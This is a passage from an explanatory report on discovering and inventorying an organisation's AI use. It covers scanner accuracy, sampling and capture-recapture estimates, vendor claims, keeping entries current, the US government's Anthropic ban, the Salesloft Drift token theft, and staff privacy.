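Finding 5 has the opposite problem. Three departments send requests through the gateway to draft replies to customers, sort invoices and summarise staff complaints. The cloud log shows only one caller, so a team that makes one entry per service identity will record the three use cases as one. The team can separate them using the gateway's logs if each department has its own key.

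The company has four use cases, and its scanners reported five findings. The raw count is almost right only because the two errors nearly cancel out.

Some identifiers are safe to match on, such as a repository's permanent number, an image hash, a key's fingerprint, or a service identity together with its account number. Names are less reliable, as research on software bills of materials (SBOMs) shows. An SBOM lists the packages in a program, as an AI-BOM lists its models and datasets. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) compared three SBOM generators, cdxgen, Syft and Trivy. In one project, cdxgen and Trivy listed a package under its alias, `react-dom`, while Syft used its real name, `@hot-loader/react-dom`. Combining the lists by name would have counted the package twice.

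A single tool can also produce duplicates. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SBOM that lists version 3.7.3 of `jekyll` twice, once with its licence and once without. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which a Microsoft generator repeated an average of 13.71% of the libraries in Python projects.

Assets that share an identifier do not always serve the same purpose. For example, hundreds of images may be built on the same base image. If software merges all assets that share an identifier, it may join system A to B through a key and B to C through a base image, putting unrelated systems in one entry. It is safer to let software merge only repeated records of the same asset. The software can still link related assets, ignoring identifiers that many teams share, and a person can decide whether the linked assets form one use case.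 The team should also keep the original findings so that it can undo a bad merge.

The link between code and deployment matters most, because the code may show what a program does and the deployment shows that it runs. A build system can write the repository and commit into every image it makes, and the platform that runs the images lists their hashes. SLSA, a security framework that Google introduced in 2021, has a stricter version of this. Zhang and colleagues describe its central idea as build provenance, a verifiable record of who built a piece of software, how, and from what. SLSA's lowest level requires no such record, so a company that says it follows SLSA may still have no record for matching its images to their code.

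Without build records, the team can search deployment settings for the repository's name, but it should mark any match as a guess. A repository with no known deployment may still be in use on a laptop or in an account that the scanner can't read, or it may contain AI traces that don't reflect its owners' use of AI. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) began with 2,926 repositories that contained settings for coding agents. In 42 of them, the only such settings were inside third-party packages copied into the repository.

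### Finding an owner and a purpose

A scanner can suggest owners, such as whoever created the key, the team named in the cloud account's labels, the department that pays the bill, or the people who last changed the code. Any of these can be wrong. The person who created the key may have left, and the last code change may have come from a security team that updated one package in 500 repositories. SBOMs don't help identify owners, because their supplier field is meant for the software's maker rather than the person responsible for it inside the company, and none of the generators that Prado and colleagues tested ever filled it in.

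The team may need to ask two or three people before it finds someone who can change or stop the use. Showing them the evidence helps. "Your service called a model 300 times last month. What do you do with the answers?" is easier to answer than "Do you own an AI system?" The team also needs to know who the output affects and whether anyone uses the same system for something else. If the owner of the CV tool says managers also use it to choose staff for promotion, the company has another use case, even though no scanner has found another asset.

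If nobody claims an asset, the question of who owns it should go to the manager of the account or department by a fixed date, and the inventory should list the owner as unknown until then. Some IT departments switch off unclaimed systems and wait for complaints, which is reasonable for an idle test server but not for a model that may be setting the order in which a nurse calls patients.

### Why good scanners raise many false alarms

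Suppose a company has 2,000 repositories, of which 200 use AI. Its scanner has a recall of 90% and a *false-positive rate* of 5%, meaning it wrongly flags 5% of the repositories without AI.

| | Uses AI | Does not use AI | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 1,710 | 1,730 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Precision is 67%, because 180 of the 270 alerts are correct. The scanner correctly classifies 95% of the repositories without AI, but there are nine times as many of them as repositories with AI, so the remaining 5% produce a third of all alerts.

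Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of repositories that use AI. If only 40 of the 2,000 repositories used AI, the same scanner would produce 36 true alerts and 98 false ones, for a precision of 27%. If 1,000 used AI, precision would be 95%. A vendor that tests its product on a collection full of AI projects can therefore report much higher precision than a customer with few AI projects will get. A buyer should instead ask for recall and the false-positive rate, and use them to calculate precision for a range of plausible base rates.

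False alarms are easier to deal with than misses because they are all among the 270 alerts, which one person could check in 45 hours at ten minutes each. The 20 missed repositories are among the 1,730 that raised no alert, so nobody has a reason to open them.

### Sampling what the scanner did not flag

The team can estimate the number of misses by checking a random sample of the unflagged repositories. Suppose it checks 300 of the 1,730 and finds three that use AI. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 17 misses in all. The team has already confirmed that 180 of the flagged repositories use AI, so estimated recall is 180 / (180 + 17), or about 91%.

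The sample contained only three misses, and another sample might have contained one or six. The 95% interval for the share of misses is about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 4 to 50 repositories, so recall could be anywhere from about 78% to 98%. Even if the team had found no misses in the sample, there could still have been about 21 overall, and recall could have been as low as 90%.

Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample may contain no misses and wrongly suggest perfect recall. In this example the scanner missed 20 repositories, but a team that checked only 30 would have about a 70% chance of finding none of those 20.

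Lawyers doing e-discovery, the search of electronic documents for evidence in lawsuits, had this problem before AI teams did. They need to know how many relevant documents their software missed. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators grossly exaggerate how accurately sampling can measure this. One of its examples is the phrase "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level", which means only that 385 documents were sampled at random.

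The ±5% does not apply to recall, because recall is estimated only from the repositories that use AI, and a random sample of 385 from the company's 2,000 repositories would contain only about 38 of those. If the scanner had flagged 35 of the 38, estimated recall would be 92%, with an interval from 79% to 98%. The team can get a more precise estimate with the same effort by dividing the unflagged repositories into groups and checking more of those with weak signs of AI, such as an unexplained keyword, as long as it weights the results by the size of each group.

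*AgentTorrent* (2026), a dataset of settings and other files for coding agents on GitHub, shows how much an estimate of recall can depend on the repositories where a search found nothing. In 100 repositories where the search had found something, it had found 383 of 386 agent settings, or 99%. Among 200 repositories where it had found nothing, one contained a setting it had missed. That group had 29,955 repositories, so the sample suggests that about 150 of them contain missed settings, with a 95% interval extending up to 833. The 99% figure excludes these repositories, so it is not the search's overall recall.

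Whoever checks the sample needs to use a different method from the scanner's to find AI, or they will miss the same things. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the example of squash merges, which combine several saved changes into one and erase the labels that coding agents leave. A checker who reads the same history as the scanner will also find no sign of an agent, even if one was involved. In *AgentTorrent*, AI agents labelled the samples, and separate agents running the same model relabelled a fifth of them. The two sets of labels differed on only 7 of 650 items. This shows that the model is consistent, but if it misinterprets a type of file, both sets will contain the same mistake.

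The results also go out of date. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for 12 agents and checked its methods against 495 hand-made labels, an average of about 41 per agent. It concludes that the agents' conventions change so quickly that detectors need continuous recalibration. A recall figure measured in the spring may therefore not hold in the autumn, even for the same scanner and repositories.

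All these figures are for repositories. Recall for use cases can be higher, because scanners have four chances to find a use case that has a repository, an image, a key and a log entry. It can also be lower, if the missed repositories each contain several uses.

### Estimating the unseen from two sources

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, tagging them and putting them back, then catching more and seeing how many have tags. A team can use this method, called *capture-recapture*, on an inventory if it has two separate sources. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in a large program.

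Suppose technical scans find 120 use cases and staff declare 90, with 60 on both lists. The company then knows of 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 use cases. The estimate of the true number, *N*, takes four steps:

1. The scans found 120 of the *N* use cases, so their recall is 120/*N*.
2. The declarations provide 90 use cases that people reported without the scanner's help. The scans found 60 of these, or two-thirds.
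3. If the scans are equally likely to find a use case whether or not anyone declared it, their recall among the declared use cases is the same as their recall overall. Therefore 60/90 = 120/*N*.
4. Rearranging gives *N* = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180.

An estimated 30 use cases are on neither list. The scans found 67% of the estimated total, the declarations 50%, and the two together 83%. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 161 to 198 for the total, allowing only for chance. The method is attractive because it doesn't need a list of all the company's AI. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the same method for two inspectors looking for faults, which needs only the number of faults each found alone and the number both found.

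The weak point is step 3. A large, well-documented system is easy to scan and is also likely to have an owner who declares it. A script on somebody's server is hard to find either way. The following company produces exactly the same counts:

| | True number | Found by scans | Declared | On both lists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Well-documented use cases | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Obscure use cases | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
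| Total | 300 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

Within each row, the two sources are independent. The scans find 80% of the well-documented use cases and 20% of the obscure ones, whether or not staff declared them. But the totals give an estimate of 180 use cases, when the true number is 300. The company would believe it knew of 83% of its use cases when it knew of half.

Two detection methods are *positively dependent* when something found by one is more likely to be found by the other. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this is common in public health and demography, where it makes estimates of the total too low. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. Two commercial scanners would probably have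 the same problem, since they search for many of the same libraries and services. Scans and staff declarations are a better pair, but they are still not independent.

If the team knows which use cases are obscure, it can make a separate estimate for each row. This gives 80 × 70 / 56 = 100 and 40 × 20 / 4 = 200, both correct. But the estimate of 200 depends on only four matches. It would have been 267 with three matches and 160 with five.

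Dependence can also make the estimate too high. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals* mentions clinics that serve separate neighbourhoods, so hardly any patient could appear in both sets of records. Cloud and laptop scans are similar. If one found 120 use cases and the other 90, with only six in common, the formula would give 1,800, but the low overlap would only show that the scanners had searched different places.

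Merging errors also distort the estimate. If the team misses ten of the 60 matches because the two sources use different names, the estimate rises from 180 to 216. If it wrongly matches ten more pairs, the estimate falls to 154. False positives raise the estimate, so the team should confirm every use case before counting it. The two lists also have to cover the same period. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) lists a closed population, one that nothing enters or leaves, among the method's standard assumptions. If staff declare their AI in March and the scan takes place in September, some use cases will have started or ended in between.

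Robbes and colleagues used similar reasoning for their upper estimate of coding agent adoption. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, 2,058 of the 2,853 remaining repositories with agent settings (72%) also had commits credited to one of the agents. Commits may reveal a smaller share of all agent use, because developers who save an agent's settings openly may also be more willing to credit it in their commits.

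Capture-recapture cannot estimate AI use that neither source could have found. Suppose 100 recruiters each use a personal ChatGPT account at home in their own way. The scans cannot reach their computers, and the recruiters have decided not to declare the use. The counts remain 120, 90 and 60, so the estimate remains 180. A third source would help only if it could reach these people. More sources also let a statistician allow for some kinds of dependence between sources, but *Dependence-robust confidence intervals* warns that the assumptions behind such models may be impossible to verify.

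The estimate is most useful as a warning that an inventory is incomplete. If an estimate from two sources with similar reach is that 30 use cases are missing, there are probably at least that many, and the search should continue. An estimate of zero would be poor evidence that the inventory is complete.

### Planting test assets

A team can also test its scanners by planting AI assets and counting how many the scanners find. These might include a renamed model file, a notebook that calls a model, an endpoint in an unusual cloud region, an application that uses an internal wrapper, and a small agent on a laptop. If the scanners find 15 out of 20, recall on the planted assets is 75%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 91%.

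Unlike sampling and capture-recapture, this test has a known right answer. It can also show which scanner failed and how long detection took. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose what to plant. Someone who knows the scanner's rules may plant assets it can easily find, or awkward cases that rarely occur in practice. Canale and Soulis faced the same difficulty with the agents they wrote for their laptop test. It is better for someone who does not operate the scanner to choose the assets, basing them on AI that the company previously found by accident.

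Planted assets can also test whether detections are merged correctly. If the team plants one use case with a repository, an image, a key and a running service, the inventory should show one entry. The keys need low spending limits and no access to real data. The team should also keep a private list of everything it has planted, so that it can remove it all afterwards and avoid leaving unrecorded AI behind.

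### What "full visibility" means

Vendors seldom publish calculations like these, though Microsoft and Holistic AI have both advertised full visibility. Holistic AI's *What is AI Discovery?* defines discovery as finding "all AI systems, models, and AI related work" in an organisation, and describes the company's platform as the most comprehensive view available. The same page says that customers connect their platforms and choose which repositories, projects or environments to scan. The platform can therefore find at most what its software recognises in the places the customer has selected, and the page gives no recall figure for those places. The platform also records what it finds as artifacts, which somebody still has to turn into use cases.

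The page's example is a financial company that finds a credit-scoring model nobody had reported. Such a discovery would be valuable, but it would not show how many other models the platform missed.

Canale and Soulis repeat the claim that security teams see about a third of their AI, which comes from a press release by the security company Snyk, *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026). Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Snyk analysed about 1.39 million repositories from 3,044 customer accounts and found an average of 0.080 models per repository. When it also counted agent frameworks, MCP servers, datasets, packages and other supporting components, the average rose to 0.241 components per repository. The one-third figure is the share of these components that are models,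 0.080 divided by 0.241, or 33%.

The one-third figure is therefore the share of AI components that are models. Snyk did not compare its scans with any security team's list. The claim relies on a typical team knowing about every model and no other components, and the only support for this in the press release is an executive's account of conversations with security leaders. What a team knows about could range from none of its AI, if it has no list, to everything Snyk's scan found, if it has read the scan.

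The result also depends on what counts as one item. Suppose a chatbot uses one model, one agent framework and one database. A company that lists the chatbot, its owner and its model has recorded the use case but, by Snyk's method, only one of the three AI components. Virtualization Review also reports more than 415,000 "model occurrences" in the same data, or about 0.30 per repository. That is more than the 0.241 per repository for all components together, so Snyk presumably merged repeated occurrences before it calculated the ratio.

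Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), the first edition of the research, had a similar ratio, with 0.24 models and 0.68 components per repository. The stable ratio is decent evidence that models come with other parts worth recording. But both averages fell by about two-thirds between the editions. Snyk says AI use is growing, so the two groups of customers were probably very different.

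The claim has lost its context as others have repeated it. Futurum Group's *Are Enterprises Ignoring Two-Thirds of Their AI Security Risks?* reports that enterprises "can identify only roughly one-third of their actual AI footprint", as if this were a measured figure.

*The State of Product Security in the AI Era Report*, from Cycode, another security vendor, says in its headline that only 19% of organisations have visibility of their AI. The figure comes from a survey of more than 400 security chiefs and practitioners, 81% of whom lacked visibility into AI use, according to Digital IT News' *AI-Generated Code*. It is a share of organisations, so it doesn't show how much of its AI each one has found. An organisation that had found 90% of its AI could be among the 81% if its security chief was worried about the rest, and one that had found 20% could be among the 19% if its chief was confident.

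### Independent tests

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of commercial AI discovery tools. Such a test would run several products on the same systems, using a known list of the AI in them, and report what each one found and missed.

Buyers will find rankings instead, often by companies that sell one of the products. *10 Best Shadow AI Detection Tools for 2026*, which Milovanovic wrote for the vendor Knostic, recommends Knostic's own product to buyers who want "enterprise-wide visibility". The ranking relies on publicly documented features, which are a fair guide to what a product is meant to do but not to how well it does it. Torii, which sells software for managing online subscriptions, gives its own tool the most stars in a comparison of five.

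Tests of AI-BOM generators don't fill the gap. Erfan et al. and Pepe et al. both started from known AI models or projects, so the generators never had to discover that a model existed.

The nearest evidence comes from ordinary SBOM generators, which search repositories for packages much as an AI scanner searches for AI libraries. Wang and colleagues ran six of them on 3,287 repositories in October 2024. Pairs of tools agreed on only 8% to 13% of packages on average, depending on the programming language. A year later, with newer versions of the tools, they agreed on 7% to 9%. Some of the disagreement was over package versions and other identifiers. On C and C++ projects, one pair of tools agreed on 76% of packages by name alone, but on only 3% when those details also had to match.

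The researchers also compared the tools with a checked list of packages for 100 Python repositories:

| Tool | Repositories with a valid result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gh-sbom | 36 | 74% | 59% |
| cdxgen | 98 | 30% | 43% |
| sbom-tool | 100 | 15% | 24% |
| ort | 84 | 12% | 17% |
| Syft | 100 | 18% | 12% |
| scancode | 100 | No matches | No matches |

The best result, from gh-sbom, covers only the 36 of 100 repositories for which it produced a valid file. The tool depends on a GitHub feature that many projects had switched off. If the other 64 had a similar number of packages each, its recall across all 100 would be about 21%, lower than cdxgen's. The precision figures may be too low, because the checked list contained only the packages that a project clearly depends on, and some tools also report packages that those packages need.

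Prado and colleagues got much better results for one of the same tools. They tested three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and checked the results against *lockfiles*, which record the exact version of every package and which they treated as correct. Cdxgen found about 99% of the packages in both languages. Syft found 44% in JavaScript and 100% in Rust, and Trivy found 33% in JavaScript and 84% in Rust.

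These tests were easier because every project had a fresh lockfile that the tools could read. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which a reader could mistake for proof that a project used no packages. Cdxgen's recall in Rust fell to 3%. A tool that scores 99% on projects with fresh lockfiles can therefore score far lower on a company's own repositories.

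Many of the misses were deliberate. Syft and Trivy leave out packages that only developers need, such as testing tools, although neither does so consistently. In one JavaScript project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages used by the finished program and none of the 4,930 used in development. In projects with a different package manager, it listed both kinds. Cdxgen skipped every folder called `examples`. AI scanners have to make similar choices about tests, examples and copied code, which is another reason their totals differ.

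Upgrading a tool can also change its results. Wang and colleagues compared each tool's output with that of its version from a year earlier and found average agreement on packages of only 47% to 53%. A company that upgrades its scanner could see new assets appear and old ones vanish, even if its code has not changed.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI discovery. An AI scanner needs to recognise only one AI library to flag a repository, which is easier than listing every package, but it also has the harder task of finding models, keys and agents that no package file mentions. The studies do show that a product's popularity and the number of languages it supports are poor guides to its accuracy.

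A buyer can run a small test before signing a contract. The test needs perhaps 100 repositories and a few cloud accounts that somebody has searched by hand, with some AI assets planted in them. Each vendor should scan the same systems without help from the people who know the answers. Each should also hand over the full list of detections, not just a total, because two products that each report 60 AI assets may have found the same 60 or may have only ten in common.

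## Keeping the inventory current and acting on it

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The 2025 federal AI inventory, which OMB published in April, still mentioned Claude 25 times, according to Government Executive. The entries described uses in 2025, and agencies had ended some of them by the time the inventory was published. In October the General Services Administration, which negotiates government-wide purchases, arranged a 40% discount on Claude for agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). An agency that changed Claude's status from "approved" to "banned" in March might have had to change it back by November. The status field therefore needs a date and the name of whoever made the decision.

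### Keeping entries up to date

Entries also go out of date when owners leave, suppliers change models or a team finds a second use for an old key. No single check catches all of this:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan | New assets, and assets that have disappeared | Changes of purpose |
| Check when developers merge code | New calls to a model, before they go live | Settings on the live server; code kept elsewhere |
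| Registration before a key or purchase | Owner and purpose, before the use begins | Free tools and personal accounts |
| Re-confirmation by the owner | Changes of purpose or of the people affected | Uses that have no entry |
| Retirement check | Keys and connections that outlive their use | Uses that run only once a year |

The most useful result of a scheduled scan is the list of differences from the last one. If an asset disappears from the results, somebody may have deleted it, or the scanner may have lost access to it. For laptops, Canale and Soulis treat more than a day without a scan summary as a warning sign. They also found that the names and addresses in a scanner's catalogue change monthly, so the catalogue needs regular updates.

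Before a code change is merged, an automated check can scan the changed files for a new model, provider or agent setting. If it finds one, it prompts the developer for an inventory entry number. The developer knows then what the addition is for, but may not remember a year later. It is sensible to start with a comment that the developer can override, because a false alarm that delays an urgent fix will give developers a reason to turn the check off.

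The team that issues API keys and the purchasing department can also ask for an inventory number. Each use case should get its own key, so that the logs show which use case made a call. Registration has to be quick, because a developer facing a six-week wait can open a personal account with the provider in a few minutes.

Owners should confirm their entries at least once a year, as the IRS requires, and more often for high-risk uses. Each request for confirmation should again include evidence, such as a rise in calls from 300 to 9,000 in a month, which may point to a second use. Keys that expire unless the owner replies give owners a reason to answer, but they are too risky for a system that must not stop without warning.

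The team should check with the owner before retiring an entry that shows no recent calls, because a model that helps to set annual bonuses, for example, may run only in December. Once the owner agrees that the use is over, the team should revoke its keys and OAuth permissions, delete its endpoints and cancel any scheduled scripts before marking the entry as retired.

### How unapproved tools could multiply

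Retirement matters more if agents' scripts can create further tools. Canale and Soulis describe this with a simple model:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

*X*ₜ is the number of unapproved tools in month *t*, and *A*ₜ is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of those employees makes ρ new tools a month. A share δ of the tools is removed or abandoned each month. A share φ of the tools can create others, and each tool that can do so makes σ new ones a month.

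The number of tools eventually levels off if σφ is less than δ, but grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ, because tools then multiply faster than they disappear.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who all use unapproved agents, and each makes one tool every two months (ρ = 0.5). A fifth of the tools can create others (φ = 0.2), and each of those also makes one every two months (σ = 0.5), so σφ is 0.10. The company starts with 1,000 unapproved tools. If it loses 5% a month, then in the first month 50 tools disappear, existing tools create 100 and employees create 500, for a new total of 1,550. The table compares this with a company that loses 15% a month:

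| Month | 5% retired each month | 15% retired each month |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 9,754 | 5,137 |
| 24 | 25,476 | 7,372 |
| 60 | 195,471 | 9,585 |

The right-hand column levels off at 500 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10,000 tools, or ten per employee. Canale and Soulis get the same result in their illustration, where it is ten times the level without agents. Faster retirement therefore stops the exponential growth but leaves far more tools than before. The company would also have to reduce the number of new tools, for example by offering approved alternatives or limiting which MCP servers an agent can start.

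The left-hand column is not a forecast, because the model leaves out limits on people's attention, computing budget and useful tasks. Those limits mean that no organisation will reach 195 unapproved tools per employee. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. The closest evidence they cite is that tools which change something, rather than just read it, rose from 27% to 65% of MCP use in little more than a year. This shows that agents are taking more actions, but it doesn't show that tools are creating other tools.

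A company can't work out σ from its total either. If its tools created no others and it retired 5% a month, its numbers would match those in the right-hand column. It would need to record whether a person, an agent or another tool made each new item, which is an easy field to add to the inventory.

### When a supplier becomes unavailable

A good test of an inventory is how quickly it can be used to list every use of one model or supplier. The whole US government faced this test when Trump ordered it to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase out existing uses. The order followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, advised contractors to look for direct use of Claude, tools built on it, and Claude inside other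 companies' products.

The public inventories only partly showed where agencies used Claude. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed those of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, "almost certainly an undercount". The Treasury's did not mention Claude, although roughly 100 of its engineers used Anthropic products for coding. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a more useful entry for a security tool, which recorded both the supplier, Andesite AI, and the tool's use of Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A full-text search for "Claude" would have found this entry, but a search of supplier names for "Anthropic" would not.

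Replacing Claude was easy where another model was ready. The Treasury's engineers moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The State Department removed Claude from its internal chatbot, StateChat, which already supported several models. Staff who had built their own versions on Claude had until 6 March to switch. However, Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that after the change, the chatbot's information ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services turned off staff access before asking its divisions to work out which systems depended on Claude.

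The Pentagon took much longer. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* published a memo of 6 March that gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove the technology. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found a nearly identical memo of 2 April that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. By 9 July, 98 of the 180 days had passed, and contractors who had received no earlier notice had 23 days to search.

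Those contractors also had to certify that they had complied. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) quotes a government contracts lawyer who thought most vendors would find it very hard to vouch for their entire supply chain. They might not even be able to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said on 10 September that about 90% of its classified systems had moved to other models. In early October, a little over seven months after the order, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cited the BBC in reporting that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, later than planned because Claude was in several systems. Capacity's *Replacing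 Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) had reported a much longer forecast in March.

No agency has published how much of this time it spent searching. According to Scientific American, the work was also delayed because staff had to remove each integration separately and its replacement had to pass security reviews. A complete inventory would not have shortened those reviews, but it could have shown which systems had no alternative, so that their reviews started first. Michael himself called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

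The legal position also kept changing. The Pentagon narrowed its ban on business with Anthropic so that it covered only work on defence contracts. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a district judge found the government's actions against Anthropic illegal. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A contractor with civilian and military customers therefore needed to know which contract each use of Claude served. It also had reason to keep the inventory entries for uses it had removed, in case it could restore those uses.

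Users had no time to prepare when two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, became unavailable in June. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the government's order arrived on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, and the company took both models offline that day. The order barred only foreign nationals from using them. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) explains that this included those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, so the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Lawfare calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that some access to Mythos 5 returned on 26 June. Anthropic began to restore both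 models fully on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Fable 5 had been widely available for less than a week, so even a monthly inventory could have missed it. Request logs would have been the best place to look. Companies also needed the exact model name, because one that had recorded only "Claude" would have had to check every system using Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover.

An organisation can practise using its inventory by choosing a model at random and timing how long it takes to list every use of it and who owns each one. It should then check the list against bills and logs, because a list produced quickly may be incomplete.

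### When attackers steal an integration's access

Drift, made by Salesloft, is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies could connect it to Salesforce, where many firms keep customer records. In August 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens, the credentials behind these connections, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that used Drift. TechCentral.ie's *Hackers steal data from Salesforce instances in widespread campaign* (2025) reports that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

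The theft ran from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but did not mention that attackers had stolen them. Google's security researchers disclosed the theft on 26 August. Two days later Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, widened the warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift. The attackers had also used Drift's email integration to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Says Customer Support Data Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach*.

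A customer therefore had to find out whether it used Drift, which of its other systems Drift could reach, and what those systems contained. An inventory entry reading "website chatbot, supplier Salesloft" would have shown only that the customer used Drift. An entry that listed the Salesforce connection would have seemed complete on 26 August, but two days later it would have been inadequate if Drift was also connected to email.

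Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said it searched its stolen Salesforce data, which included support cases where customers sometimes paste passwords and keys. It found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. According to BeyondMachines' *Cloudflare reports customer data breach in Salesloft Drift supply chain attack*, the company learned of the breach on 23 August and informed affected customers ten days later, on 2 September. The theft had begun 15 days before Cloudflare learned of it.

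The inventory would have helped most with working out what the attackers could have taken. It could also have reduced the damage in advance if a company had used it to remove unneeded connections, since a firm that had stopped using Drift but left its token valid could still have been exposed. Better discovery would not have shortened the first 15 days much, because customers could not know that somebody had stolen tokens from Salesloft. *Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Salesloft and Salesforce cut off Drift's access for everyone, so customers did not each have to find and close the connection.

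### Approve, restrict, replace or remove

Most finds are less urgent. The marketing manager who uses a personal Claude subscription to sort customer complaints has a sensible use for the tool but no agreement covering the customers' data. The company could approve the use and move it to a business account with suitable terms, or restrict it, for example to complaints without names. If an approved assistant does the job equally well, the manager could switch to that. Removal makes sense if the data is too sensitive for any of these options, or if nobody needs the result.

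The inventory should record the decision, the reason for it and a review date. The IT department does not have to take over an approved system. In the study of 27 shadow systems that Canale and Soulis cite, some stayed under the control of the business unit that created them.

Deleting an agent's app may leave its scripts and MCP servers behind, so the team has to look for those too. It should also ask who relies on the results before turning anything off.

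### Blocking and informing

A company that finds an unapproved agent can block it at once or tell the user about the rules. Canale and Soulis favour telling the user. They argue that blocking pushes people towards personal devices and web pages that the company can't see, that most employees act in good faith, and that companies already have software for blocking programs and websites. Their detector opens a notice containing the AI policy and the approved tools, and requires the user to acknowledge the notice. It records which version of the text the user saw and keeps reopening the notice until the agent is gone.

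One official whom Vincent interviewed pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether any of this was government work, but an employer whose own tools are much slower should expect some staff to be tempted to use outside ones.

The notice has weaknesses too. It appears even when a user's tools are approved, and people learn to click through messages they see too often. Canale and Soulis have not yet tested whether it changes what employees do. Acknowledging the policy also doesn't protect data that an agent is already sending to an unknown company.

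Informing people is a reasonable default when the likely harm is small or easy to reverse. If an attacker has a token or an agent is deleting files, the company should cut off access first and explain afterwards. In cases between these, a notice with a deadline, an approved alternative and a named contact will probably work better than a ban alone.

### Discovery and staff privacy

Employees may object that a program that checks their laptops for AI every hour is surveillance. Canale and Soulis agree that it is a monitoring tool and should meet the rules for one. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for the monitoring. For a company this is usually its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure, but public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks. Consent is a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse freely,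 so clicking "I have read this" on a notice does not count as consent. The employer must also tell staff what it collects, gather no more than it needs, and assess the effects on staff if the risk to them is likely to be high. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop requires this assessment.

French law also requires employers to tell employees about a monitoring device before using it to collect information about them. An employer with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council, a body of elected staff representatives, before introducing technology that can monitor their activity. Any limit on employees' rights must be justified and proportionate. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check for less intrusive methods. Canale and Soulis recommend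 a first phase in which the scanner reports findings but shows no notices. An employer in France would have to complete these steps even before that first phase.

Their main reply to the objection is to collect the names of tools and no content. Agent Detector reads the settings files of AI tools but not prompts or documents, and it does not keep the values of keys. If a setting contains a web address, the tool records only the server name. An inventory needs little more than this from a laptop, since the owner has to explain the purpose anyway.

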